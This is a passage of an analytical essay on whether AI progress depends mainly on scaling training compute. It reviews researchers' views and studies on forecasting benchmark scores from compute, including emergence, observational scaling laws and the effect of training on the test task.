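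Sutskever calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, give or take a few years. He says it is now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". Pretraining data are finite, he notes, and he does not believe that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He also thinks that testing a new idea does not require the largest computers. His example is the transformer, which researchers developed on at most 64 processors from 2017, roughly equal to two of today's. Patel replied that the transformer became the standard only after people had validated it with more and more compute, and Sutskever agreed.

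Three days later, Sutskever clarified on X that scaling current methods will keep bringing improvements and will not stall, but that "something important" will still be missing, as The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) reports. This is closer to a restatement than to walking back his comments, as The Decoder described it, since he had already told Patel that a hundred times the scale would certainly make a difference.

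Sutskever's claim is therefore compatible with every successful scaling law, including new ones for reinforcement learning. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits an S-shaped curve to a model's success rate as training compute grows. Progress starts slowly, speeds up, then levels off at a ceiling, and it is predictable after the earliest stage. This partly answers Patel's objection that reinforcement learning has no scaling law like pretraining's. But the 1,000 test problems were held out from the same collection used for training, so the curve measures improvement on familiar kinds of problem, not the unfamiliar kinds that concern Sutskever.

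Amodei's bet on training with many different tasks addresses the complaint more directly. If he is right, models should improve on kinds of tasks their developers left out of training and need fewer examples to learn them.

### Hooker on size and adaptation

Hooker (2024) makes the most quantitative argument against relying on model size. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, she pointed out that Llama-3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms Falcon 180B. Aya 23 8B likewise outperforms BLOOM 176B with about 4.5% of the parameters. She also plotted two years of entries to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, and found that a growing number of models above 13 billion parameters scored lower than the best model below that size.

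The examples show that parameter counts are a poor guide to ability, but parameters are only one part of training compute. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues, 2024) notes that developers often train small models well past the compute-optimal ratio. Llama-3 8B was trained on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter, or about 15 trillion in all, according to AIMultiple's *LLM Scaling Laws*. BLOOM was trained on only about two tokens per parameter, a tenth of Chinchilla's ratio, which makes it easy to outperform.

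The 6ND rule gives a fairer comparison for Falcon, whose developers used 3.5 trillion tokens:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Approximate training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Falcon 180B | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 4 × 10^24 FLOP |

Falcon had more than 20 times as many parameters as Llama but used only about five times as much compute. This weakens Hooker's point but doesn't refute it, because Llama still did better with less compute. However, part of Llama's advantage was that it trained on four times as much text, which a defender of scale will count as scale.

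The leaderboard trend is weaker evidence because it compares the best small model with every large model submitted, including poor ones. The trend would look much the same if the best large models had stayed well ahead throughout.

Hooker's *On the Slow Death of Scaling* credits recent progress to techniques that add little training compute, such as step-by-step reasoning, training on instructions, and distillation. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, so the small model's success is partly due to the compute used to train the larger one.

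By February 2026 her position had hardened. In *Making models bigger won't get us far, AI must adapt like humans*, published in The Indian Express, she said that scaling laws "are broken now" and that the transformer is dead. She said this because she doubts that anyone will make a model four times larger in the coming year, as developers used to. That would mean only that larger models have become too expensive for what they add, which can happen while the scaling law holds perfectly, because its exponent is small.

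She agrees with Amodei that reinforcement learning still brings large returns, and she likes it partly because it takes far less compute than pretraining. But Sutskever had told Patel that companies may now spend more compute on reinforcement learning than on pretraining, though his only source was what people say on Twitter. If he is right, the method she prefers now also uses compute at scale.

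Hooker's company, Adaption Labs, is building models that keep learning from new data and spend less compute on easy questions. She says continual learning today mostly means retraining a model on more data, which is expensive. Her company wants to change a model's behaviour without retraining, either by editing its parameters directly or by changing how it selects its output. She described these as aims and gave no results. A large laboratory can reply that it already releases new models often, and that a model that changes with each user is harder to test, but neither reply offers a way for a model to learn from a correction on the spot, as Hooker wants.

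### Altman's bet on a new architecture

Altman, one of the most prominent advocates of scale, said in early 2026, "I bet there is another new architecture to find," and expected it to be as large a gain as the transformer was over the LSTM. Marcus quotes the remark, with some cuts, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* and treats it as a retreat. Fourteen months before making it, Altman had claimed to know how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people in all areas.

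The words Marcus quotes don't support his headline. Altman said that a better architecture exists and that researchers should use AI to help look for it. He didn't say that AGI depends on finding it. He was probably speaking at TreeHacks, a student hackathon at Stanford, in February. The Stanford Daily's *Sam Altman projects AGI development, AI integration at TreeHacks* (2026) reports that he told second-year students they would graduate into a world with AGI. He also said GPT-2 had convinced him that the scaling hypothesis was right. A few months later, he called betting against the scaling of language models "quite misguided".

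Still, the remark counts against the strongest scaling-focused view, that architecture hardly matters once models are scaled up. Altman evidently thinks it could matter a great deal. He can hold both opinions because a better architecture would get more out of each unit of compute, and a company with a lot of compute would gain the most from it.

### What researchers think

The most widely cited survey appears in *Future of AI Research* (AAAI, 2025), a report from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. TechSpot reports that 76% of the 475 respondents said scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to lead to AGI. The report, by 24 researchers, also lists weaknesses that match the critics' complaints. According to The Decoder, these include long-term planning, continual learning, memory of particular events and causal reasoning.

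The result shows that doubts about scale are common among researchers, not just among a few dissenters with companies to promote. But 67% of the respondents worked in universities and only 19% in companies, according to van der Weij. Most academics lack the compute to train the largest models and would gain influence if ideas mattered more than budgets. People who run AI companies have the opposite incentive. AAAI also published its report in March 2025, before most of the developments that Sutskever, Hooker and Altman discussed.

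The question doesn't distinguish between doubters' views of what is missing. Someone who expects language models to need continual learning would give the same answer as someone who wants to abandon them for world models. The result is also compatible with Sutskever's clarification and Altman's remark, since a person can expect scaling to keep improving models for years and still think scaling alone is unlikely to reach AGI.

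## How well training compute predicts benchmark scores

Benchmark scores reflect the abilities that both sides are arguing about more directly than loss does. If researchers can forecast a model's score from compute before they train it, the score rises regularly with scale, at least within the training recipe they used.

Researchers forecast benchmark scores from training compute in two ways. A two-stage forecast predicts loss from compute, then the score from loss. A direct forecast fits a single curve from compute to the score. In both cases, researchers fit the curves to small models trained with the same recipe, then test them on a larger model left out of the fit.

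### From compute to loss to score

Gadre and colleagues trained 104 models, with between 11 million and 6.9 billion parameters, on three public collections of text. They fitted loss to training compute and the ratio of tokens to parameters. Then they averaged each model's error rate over 17 tasks and fitted that average to loss:

Err = h − k·exp(−cL)

Here L is the loss, and h, k and c are fitted constants. Because of the exponential term, the same reduction in loss removes more errors when loss is already low.

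The team chained the two fits to forecast the average error rate of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, using runs with about a twentieth of its compute. The forecast was off by 0.05% of the true error rate for the version trained on RedPajama, a public corpus, and by 0.14% and 2.94% for the versions trained on the other two corpora.

The smallest figure, 0.05%, was probably partly luck, because it rose to 10.64% when one model was left out of the second fit. Single tasks were much harder to forecast than the average. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the sensible ending to a description of an everyday scene, the forecast of the error rate was off by about 80% for two of the corpora and 26% for the third. Loss was easier, and the team could forecast it from runs with 1/300 of the target's compute.

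In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) wanted to forecast performance on individual tasks. Instead of general loss, they used task loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the text of the correct answers to one benchmark's questions. They trained a "ladder" of 16 models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, using 20 to 200 tokens per parameter, or 1 to 10 times the Chinchilla ratio. Training the ladder took less than 1% of the compute used for the two target models, whose performance they were forecasting.

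For each benchmark, they fitted task loss to model size and data with the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues had used for general loss. They then fitted accuracy to task loss with an S-shaped curve that is flat near guessing. These were the forecasts for the larger target, with 13 billion parameters and 5 trillion tokens:

| Benchmark | Forecast (%) | Actual (%) | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
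| MMLU | 51.3 | 51.6 | 0.3 |
| PIQA | 82.1 | 83.0 | 0.9 |
| Social IQa | 59.9 | 61.6 | 1.7 |
| HellaSwag | 85.3 | 83.2 | 2.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | 77.6 | 74.1 | 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.9 | 48.6 | 3.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 77.2 | 87.2 | 10.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 52.7 | 63.8 | 11.1 |

The good forecasts extrapolated to a target with about 200 times the compute of the largest ladder run, which used about 2 × 10^21 FLOP by the 6ND rule. The two bad forecasts were both for school science questions. In both cases, the first stage overestimated the task loss and the second underestimated the accuracy at a given loss, so both errors lowered the predicted accuracy.

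Bhagia and colleagues also dropped two benchmarks, BoolQ and Winogrande, because scores on the ladder did not rise steadily. This was sensible, but it means their average error of about 4 points applies only to the eight remaining benchmarks, which already looked regular at small scale.

### Directly from compute

OpenAI had already used compute to predict benchmark performance directly for GPT-4. It fitted a power law to smaller models, trained with a thousandth of the compute, and used it to forecast GPT-4's average log pass rate on HumanEval, a set of programming problems (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, 2025). OpenAI also noted that results on individual problems could get worse with scale even while the average improved smoothly.

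Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, tested the idea on many more benchmarks. They ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and 350 billion tokens, and measured 12 benchmarks covering common sense, general knowledge, science, mathematics and code. With the ratio held at 20 tokens per parameter, they found that one simple law fitted all of them:

−log Q = A/C^a

Q is the share of questions the model gets right, and C is training compute. The constants A and a vary by benchmark. Since −log Q is zero at a perfect score, it measures how far the model is from one. Under the law, this gap shrinks as a power of compute, much as reducible loss does.

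The law produces an S-shaped curve. If multiplying compute by some factor halves −log Q, the score, as a fraction, rises to its square root. Repeating that multiplication takes a score of 6% to 25%, then 50%, 71%, 84% and 92%. The gains start at 19 points, peak at 25 and shrink to 8, although compute grows by the same factor each time.

Multiple-choice tests need a correction, because a model that guesses among four options gets about 25% and the law assumes that scores start from zero. With G as the score from guessing, the corrected score is

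Q′ = (Q − G)/(1 − G)

Correcting for guessing turns a raw score of 40% on a four-option test into 20%, and 25% into zero. Krajewski and colleagues estimated G, the score expected from guessing, for these tests by averaging the scores of ten tiny models. The correction magnifies noise in scores near the guessing level. A raw score of 27% becomes 2.7%, and a one-point error in the raw score changes that by half. The researchers therefore excluded runs that scored less than 5 points above guessing from the fit.

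For the main test, the researchers fitted the law to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and forecast runs with up to 6.7 times that compute. The forecasts were off by 2.0 percentage points on average, with errors ranging from 0.5 on SciQ (science questions) to 5.6 on GSM8K (school mathematics problems). A more flexible formula with extra constants had a slightly larger average error, 2.5 points. On LBPP, a programming test, the error was only 1.5 points, but the models solved so few problems that this was 13% of their score.

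They also extended the law in two ways. One version treats parameters and tokens separately. Its predictions for held-out runs, including runs with 160 tokens per parameter, were off by an average of 1.8 points. The other version predicts the chance that at least one of several attempts at a programming problem succeeds, and its predictions were off by 2.8 points.

Krajewski and colleagues also tried two-stage forecasts on the same models. These missed by an average of 4.4 or 4.7 points, depending on the curve used to convert loss to score, while the direct law missed by 1.5 in the same comparison. They attribute the larger misses to errors that compound from one stage to the next, as happened with the science questions in the ladder study. But Bhagia and colleagues had found that two-stage forecasts worked better than direct ones for MMLU and HellaSwag.

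The disagreement may come from what each team was forecasting. The Apple team forecast scores at up to 6.7 times the fitted compute, with a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters. The ladder forecasts were for models with several hundred tokens per parameter, at about 80 and 200 times the compute of the largest fitted run. An error of 2 points at 6.7 times the compute is good evidence that scores change regularly with compute, but developers planning a much larger model need forecasts that extend further.

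The law is also specific to one training recipe. The Apple team's main training data were 15% code and 10% mathematics. When they trained on ordinary web text alone, the law still fitted eight benchmarks, but scores on code and mathematics stayed at the level of guessing. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that scores vary widely across published models with different recipes, even at similar compute. The Apple team also measured models straight after pretraining, and the later training that turns them into products can change their scores.

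### Why another study found most tasks irregular

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to the models that Gadre and colleagues had trained and looked at all 46 tasks in the original test suite instead of the selected 17. Only 18 of them, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. The other 28 fell into five groups:

- inverse, where better models scored lower;
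- nonmonotonic, where scores rose and then fell, or the reverse;
- noisy, where scores improved but jumped about;
- trendless;
- breakthrough, where scores stayed flat and then shot up.

Comparing models trained on different corpora requires measuring their loss on the same validation text. They also found that the choice of this text could reverse the comparison. On CoQA, a test of questions about a passage, models trained on RedPajama scored higher at a given loss than models trained on C4, another web corpus, when loss was measured on C4. When loss was measured on computer code, the C4 models scored higher.

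Both comparisons used the same models and scores, and only the loss figures changed. The reversal therefore affects developers who compare the corpora's scores at equal loss, but not those who compare them at equal compute. This is an advantage of forecasting scores directly from compute, although each corpus still needs a separate fit.

The contrast with the Apple results has several causes, most obviously the choice of tasks. Krajewski and colleagues picked 12 popular benchmarks on which their models made clear progress. The 46 tasks include many on which small models do little better than guess, and Gadre and colleagues had kept only those where at least one fairly small model beat guessing by 10 points. CommonsenseQA passed that filter, but Lourie and colleagues still classed it as nonmonotonic.

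The models also differed in scale. Gadre's largest had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained with about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly where the Apple team's held-out runs began. Most of Gadre's other models were far smaller. A task that shows no clear trend over that range may improve later, as programming scores did once the Apple team added code to the data.

The two teams also set different standards for a good fit. Lourie and colleagues counted a task as predictable if its score followed a straight line after a simple transformation of loss. They classed an S-shaped rise as a breakthrough, because it is hard to extrapolate from its flat part. The Apple law allows an S-shape, but the team fitted the law only to runs that had already left the flat part. The Apple team therefore studied how much further a score will climb once it has started to rise, while Lourie and colleagues studied how often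 small models reveal a trend at all. Both results can be right, but a laboratory worried about an ability that no model has yet shown needs the second.

Testing details also affect whether benchmark scores appear to follow a scaling law. Lourie and colleagues compared Gadre's results with those of another project on ten shared tasks. CommonsenseQA was nonmonotonic in Gadre's data but followed a clean scaling law in the other project, which used more answer choices. BoolQ appeared to have no trend in the other project because its models covered too narrow a range of loss.

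Some of the irregularity may also come from badly tuned small models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models of 4 to 34 million parameters with many different settings. With 4 settings at each size, no scaling law for loss appeared. With 64 they could see one, and with 256 it was accurate. They argue that this problem carries over to forecasts of scores and gets worse there. This is consistent with the 2025 paper, which called forecasts unreliable "under current practice" and left open whether better technique could improve them.

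### Sudden jumps and the choice of metric

Breakthrough tasks are the hardest kind to forecast. The ability seems absent in small models and then appears suddenly in larger ones, a pattern researchers call emergence. Wei and colleagues drew attention to it in 2022. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes one of their examples, modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Small models seemed unable to do it, but accuracy suddenly began to rise after about 10^22 FLOP of training.

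Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that such jumps can come from the metric. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if every token is right. If p is the chance of getting each token right, and the tokens are independent, the chance of a correct answer is p^10:

| Chance of each token being right | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 11% |
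| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

The model's accuracy on each token improves steadily with compute, but its accuracy on complete answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. The direct law covers both. If −log p equals B/C^a, then −log(p^10) equals 10B/C^a, which is the same law with a coefficient ten times larger, so the surge disappears when accuracy is plotted as its negative log. Very low accuracy is hard to measure, however, because a test of 1,000 questions would yield only about one correct answer at the top of the table.

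The format of a test can also create a jump in scores. Bhagia and colleagues scored MMLU by checking which answer's text the model gave the highest probability, and those scores rose steadily from the smallest models up. They note that the ability to reply with the letter of the right option appears only once a model has several billion parameters.

Schaeffer's argument holds for an important class of cases, but not for all. Better metrics reduce irregular scaling but don't eliminate it, according to the literature that Lourie, Cho and colleagues review. A finer metric can also track the wrong thing. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) ranked two sets of seven weak models by the probability they assigned to the reference solutions to hard problems. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, these rankings' agreement with the models' true order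 was 0.33 on AIME and −0.05 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions.

A sudden rise in fully correct answers also matters to users, whatever its cause. Someone who needs a correct ten-step calculation can't rely on a model that usually completes eight of the steps. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) cites the result that when a task needs several skills at once, their success rates multiply, so the ability to do the task can appear suddenly even though each skill improves smoothly. If success on each of five skills rises from 60% to 90%, success on the task rises from 8% to 59%.

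Other jumps are unrelated to size. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of adding large numbers, which models suddenly did much better when prompted to work step by step. No curve fitted to scores under the old prompt would have predicted this improvement. The report adds that researchers still disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are, and that it is not yet clear whether new methods will make them easier to forecast.

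### Why an average is smoother than its parts

Gadre and colleagues could forecast the average result across 17 tasks to within 3%, but their forecasts for individual tasks were off by up to 80%. This is partly because some errors cancel in the average. If the errors on the 17 tasks were independent and similar in size, the error of their average would be about a quarter as large. But an average can change smoothly even when the results on every task in it change abruptly.

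Take 100 tasks, each with a threshold. Around its threshold, a task's score goes from about 5% to 95% while compute merely doubles. The score on task j is

S = 1/(1 + exp(−20(x − z)))

where x is the base-10 logarithm of training compute and z is that task's threshold on the same scale. Now spread the thresholds in a bell curve centred on 10^22 FLOP, with a standard deviation of one factor of ten. Two of the tasks and the average of all 100 then look like this:

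| Training compute (FLOP) | Task with threshold 10^21.5 | Task with threshold 10^22.5 | Average of 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| 10^21 | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| 10^22 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 10^23 | 100% | 100% | 84% |
| 10^24 | 100% | 100% | 98% |

The average rises gradually because at any budget only a few tasks are close to their thresholds. A forecaster with runs of up to 10^21 FLOP could fit a curve to the average and predict it well at larger budgets. But the same runs score zero on the individual tasks in the table, so the forecaster couldn't tell from them which task will cross its threshold first.

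The forecast of the average also depends on how the tasks' difficulty is spread. If the test had no tasks with thresholds between 10^22 and 10^23, the average would stop rising in that range and then resume, and a forecaster who had assumed the thresholds followed a bell curve would be wrong. The same is true of the questions in a single benchmark, so its curve depends partly on which questions it happens to include.

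*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applies similar reasoning to loss itself. In its model, a network learns discrete skills, starting with those it needs most often. If the chance of needing skill number k is proportional to 1/k², then after the network has learned the first n skills, the chance of needing one it lacks is roughly proportional to 1/n. Doubling the number of skills therefore roughly halves the reducible loss, so the loss follows a power law even though each skill is learned suddenly.

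They confirmed the prediction on toy problems and found tentative support in language models. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites further evidence from researchers who split a language model's loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs that did not show in the average. A smooth loss curve is therefore weak evidence that any particular ability will develop gradually.

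### What the 2026 methods improve

Several newer methods address specific weaknesses in these forecasts. Van Adrichem and colleagues address small models' scores of zero by giving the models hints. They show a model part of a worked solution, or let a stronger "teacher" model influence its choice of words, and vary the amount of help. Scores rise smoothly with help, even in models that otherwise fail nearly every question. The researchers fit a single surface relating scores to both compute and help, then use it to forecast how a large model will score without help.

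Delphi is a series of open models that share a recipe. A forecast that used hints and only Delphi models trained with at most 10^20 FLOP came within 3 points of the GSM8K score of a model trained with a thousand times as much compute. The larger model scored 25.9%. An ordinary curve fitted to the same small models was 13 points too low, and adding models of up to 10^22 FLOP only reduced the error to 12 points. Across five model families and three benchmarks, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

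This is the best evidence so far that small models can reveal abilities they don't yet show. But the team deliberately chose cases in which some models scored zero and others did not, where ordinary curves do worst. Delphi was the only one of the five families built as a scaling ladder, and the forecasts on it were sensitive to chance. The mean error rose from 3.3 points to 10.2 when the team used one training run per budget instead of averaging several. Hints also need a verified solution to every problem, so nobody can use them for unsolved problems.

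Benchmark scores follow a variety of curves, so in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) forecast them with a small neural network instead of a chosen formula. They trained it on 144 public training runs, each with scores on 66 tasks. Given the first 20% of a new run, the network forecasts the scores for the remaining 80%. Its average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for an S-shaped curve from loss to score, even though Hu and colleagues had given the curve the true future loss.

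The network also gives a range for each forecast, whereas most earlier forecasts had none. Its 80% ranges contained the true score 77.6% of the time, close to the target. It did well on 13 tasks that Hu and colleagues had left out of its training, and on a model that is not a pure transformer. It correctly predicted which of two runs would finish with the higher score 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the S-shaped curve.

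However, the network doesn't predict a large model's performance from smaller models. A developer has to complete the first fifth of the large run before the network can predict the rest. Its predictions help a developer decide whether to stop a disappointing run, but not whether to build a model ten times larger.

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, reduce the cost of measuring scores. They borrow item response theory from the design of school examinations. Each model has an ability θ and each question has a difficulty z, and the chance of a correct answer is

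P = 1/(1 + exp(−d(θ − z)))

where d measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Ability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute in their data, and the forecast benchmark score is the average of P over all the questions. This is the threshold example again, with difficulties estimated from real answers instead of assumed.

Truong and colleagues estimated the difficulty of 37,682 questions using 6,612 saved versions of models. They could then estimate a new model's ability from only 50 questions per benchmark, with results at least as good as those of the usual methods. An ability estimate from one benchmark also applies to another that tests the same thing. In their preferred version, the score is the probability a model gives to the correct choice, which is smoother than accuracy but isn't quite what users care about. The method also needs existing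 models' answers to estimate how hard each question is, and those answers provide little information about a question that all the models fail badly.

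## What predictable scores show about the causes of progress

If a developer can forecast a benchmark score from training compute alone, it is tempting to conclude that compute drives progress and that the rest of the training recipe hardly matters. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. With a fixed recipe, scores rise along a smooth curve as training compute grows.
2. Models built with different recipes fall near the same curve.
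3. Differences between recipes therefore affect scores much less than differences in compute do.
4. The best models' scores have risen over the years mainly because developers used more compute.

In experiments that scale up a single recipe, scores on many benchmarks are predictable, often to within a few percentage points. These experiments can't show that different recipes share a curve, because every model in them uses the same recipe. Inferring what caused past progress from a smooth curve therefore assumes that different recipes share one, which is the point in dispute.

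### Two recipes that are equally predictable

Suppose an old recipe and a new one both follow the law that Krajewski and colleagues fitted to scores (Q) and training compute (C), with an exponent of 0.2:

−log Q = A/C^0.2

The old recipe scores 50% at 10^22 FLOP. The new one always matches it with a tenth of the compute, so at 10^22 FLOP it scores what the old one would score at 10^23. Ten times the compute divides −log Q by 10^0.2, or about 1.58. With natural logarithms, the new recipe therefore lowers −log Q from 0.69 to 0.69/1.58 ≈ 0.44, which is a score of about 65%.

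| Training compute (FLOP) | Old recipe | New recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 18% | 33% |
| 10^21 | 33% | 50% |
| 10^22 | 50% | 65% |
| 10^23 | 65% | 76% |
| 10^24 | 76% | 84% |

Both columns follow the law exactly, so a forecaster could fit the law to the small runs in either column and predict the large runs without error. Switching recipes improves the score as much as multiplying the budget by ten. The two fitted laws differ only in the coefficient A, which is 37% lower for the new recipe. A forecaster who had seen only the old recipe could predict all its results correctly without learning that a better recipe was possible.

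### Many families near one curve

The argument is much stronger if models with different recipes share a curve. If dozens of developers choose different data, optimizers and layouts and their models still fall close to the same curve, those choices must matter less than compute, at least for the models they built.

How close the models appear depends partly on which ones are in the comparison. Multiply a model's training compute by its recipe's compute multiplier, and the result is its effective compute. Suppose the multipliers have a standard deviation of half a power of ten, a factor of about three, and are unrelated to budget. If training compute has a standard deviation of one power of ten, it accounts for

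1²/(1² + 0.5²) = 80%

of the variation in effective compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. Now take models with more similar budgets, so that the standard deviation of compute is only a quarter of a power of ten. Its share drops to 20%, although a better recipe is worth exactly as much as before.

The share of variation in scores that compute accounts for also differs between real samples. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied the scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Compute accounted for 32% of the variation across all the models and 45% among those from major developers. They also attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute, but they get that figure by breaking down the scores of two leading models, Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5,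 so it measures something different from the share of variation across hundreds of models.

Most of the 809 models are not very near a single curve. Even after Mertens and colleagues controlled for compute, release period and developer, major developers' models at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. Specialised fine-tuning may explain some of this gap. Distillation may explain some too, because the compute figure for a distilled model leaves out the training of the larger model it learned from.

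### Observational scaling laws

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto built scaling laws from about 100 models that others had already trained. Their main analysis used 77 base models (models that have only been pretrained) from 21 families. A family is a set of models of different sizes trained with a similar recipe, such as Llama 2.

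The analysis started with scores on eight benchmarks, covering general knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, mathematics, programming and other languages. Principal component analysis finds the weighted combinations of scores that capture most of the differences between models. One combination, a kind of general ability score, captured nearly 80% of the variation. Adding two more, which emphasise reasoning and programming, brought the total to about 97%.

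Their law has two parts:

S = θ·log C + ν

score = σ(β·S + α)

S is a model's position on these few dimensions, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the score between 0 and 1. The constants θ and ν differ between families, while β and α depend only on the task. So the recipe determines how much ability a family gets from its compute, but two models with the same abilities should get the same score on a task, even if they come from different families.

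Within each model family, general ability rose in nearly a straight line with the logarithm of compute, and the line explained more than 90% of the variation. This close fit is limited evidence, because most families include only three to five sizes, and three points often lie close to a line. The slopes varied widely between families. Ten times the compute added 0.52 to the general ability score of Llama 2 models but only 0.13 to that of OPT, an older family.

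When slopes differ this much, no single compute multiplier describes the gap between two recipes. At 10^23 FLOP, the fitted lines put Llama 2 at 0.12 and OPT at −0.15. Llama 2 could match that OPT score with about 70% less compute, but OPT would need about 120 times as much compute to match the Llama 2 score. Both figures extend a line beyond the models used to fit it, so they are illustrations rather than estimates.

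Compute alone was a poor predictor of scores when model families were pooled. Ruan and colleagues fitted curves to weaker models' scores and used the curves to forecast how stronger models would score on tasks that earlier researchers had called emergent. On two-digit multiplication, forecasts from compute were typically off by about 35 percentage points, and forecasts from the ability dimensions by about 10. On unscrambling words, the errors were about 11 and 6 points. The team also published forecasts that held up on models released later, including the much larger Llama 3.1 405B.

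"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" used GPT-4's scores on simpler benchmarks to forecast its scores on tests of agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. The forecast didn't require GPT-4's training compute, which OpenAI has not published. A good score on one test doesn't cause a good score on another, so the forecast was accurate but doesn't show what caused GPT-4's performance.

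### Why both sides can cite the result

A supporter of the scaling-focused view can point to the shared dimensions. Developers trained these families on different mixtures of web text, code and synthetic data, yet more compute raised the same general ability in all of them. On this reading, a better recipe lets a developer reach the same level of ability with less compute, and anyone with a worse recipe can catch up by using more.

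*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* partly supports the findings of Ruan and colleagues. In its larger collection of models, three dimensions again captured about 95% of the variation, but only the main one clearly rose with pretraining compute. Ruan and colleagues had found that the other two generally rose too.

Supporters of the architecture-focused view can point out that model families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into ability, and that forecasts that ignore this difference have large errors. If developers keep finding recipes that give steeper slopes, those recipes could account for most progress even while every family remains perfectly predictable. A 120-fold reduction in compute, if it were real, would also be hard to dismiss as secondary.

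The results give little evidence for either side about architecture itself. Most of the families are transformers, so the differences in efficiency probably come more from data and training than from network structure. None of the eight benchmarks tests whether a model can learn continually or plan a robot's movements, so an ability of the kind Sutton or LeCun thinks is missing could not have shown up as a fourth dimension.

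### The models nobody releases

In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's design affects its performance beyond the effect of its size. They collected 92 open models from 2019 to 2024, with 11 million to 110 billion parameters, and recorded details such as the type of attention and the share of code in the training data. Many developers don't publish their training data, so the team also had each model generate thousands of texts from an empty prompt and used these to estimate what it had been trained on.

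Adding these details to parameter and token counts improved predictions on all 12 benchmarks, by 3% to 28%. The most useful finding for developers was that a code share of 15–25% in the training data appeared to give the best balance between language and programming tasks. This is a correlation across finished models, although controlled experiments by other researchers had also found that some code helps with reasoning.

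The 3% improvement that Liu and colleagues found on some benchmarks measures the effect of fairly small design choices among transformers. To keep the comparison uniform, they included only transformers that use all their parameters on every token. Because every model in the sample was a transformer, the result would have been the same whether replacing the transformer brought no benefit or a thousandfold one. This limits how much the result supports the scaling-focused view.

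Failures are also missing. Liu and colleagues remark that training on a trillion tokens would be useless if every token were the word "the". Such a model would use as much compute as a real one of the same size and fall far below any curve, but nobody would build it. Developers test more plausible recipes on small models and drop the ones that do poorly before the expensive run. The surviving recipes tend to be good and are often copied from each other, which makes recipes look less important than they are.

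Selection can also exaggerate the gap between recipes. The 809 models that Mertens and colleagues studied include many from small developers, and some of the scatter may reflect inexperience or specialised goals. A laboratory choosing between two competent recipes would then face a smaller gap than the full sample suggests.

### Training for the kind of test

Some training recipes may score higher than others because they better prepare models for the tests. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. At equal compute, models trained after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Starting around that time, developers added instructions and question-and-answer text to pretraining data, or chose data by its effect on benchmark scores.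 This is different from training on leaked test questions, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't consider it cheating.

They then gave every model the same preparation. Each model trained on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests before taking MMLU, and on about 600,000 mathematics problems before taking GSM8K. The newer models' lead shrank to half a point on each benchmark, which was not statistically significant. A formula with compute and a term for the model's age now explained 99% of the variation in scores on MMLU and 96% on GSM8K.

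To test this explanation, the team prepared only some of the older models. Those models then led the unprepared ones by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, much like the newer models had. The format of the test also mattered. On HellaSwag and the harder ARC science questions, newer models had no significant lead when the team scored each model by which answer's text it assigned the highest probability. When the same questions were presented as multiple choice with four options, the newer models led by 11 or 12 points. They had become better at multiple choice but didn't necessarily know more.

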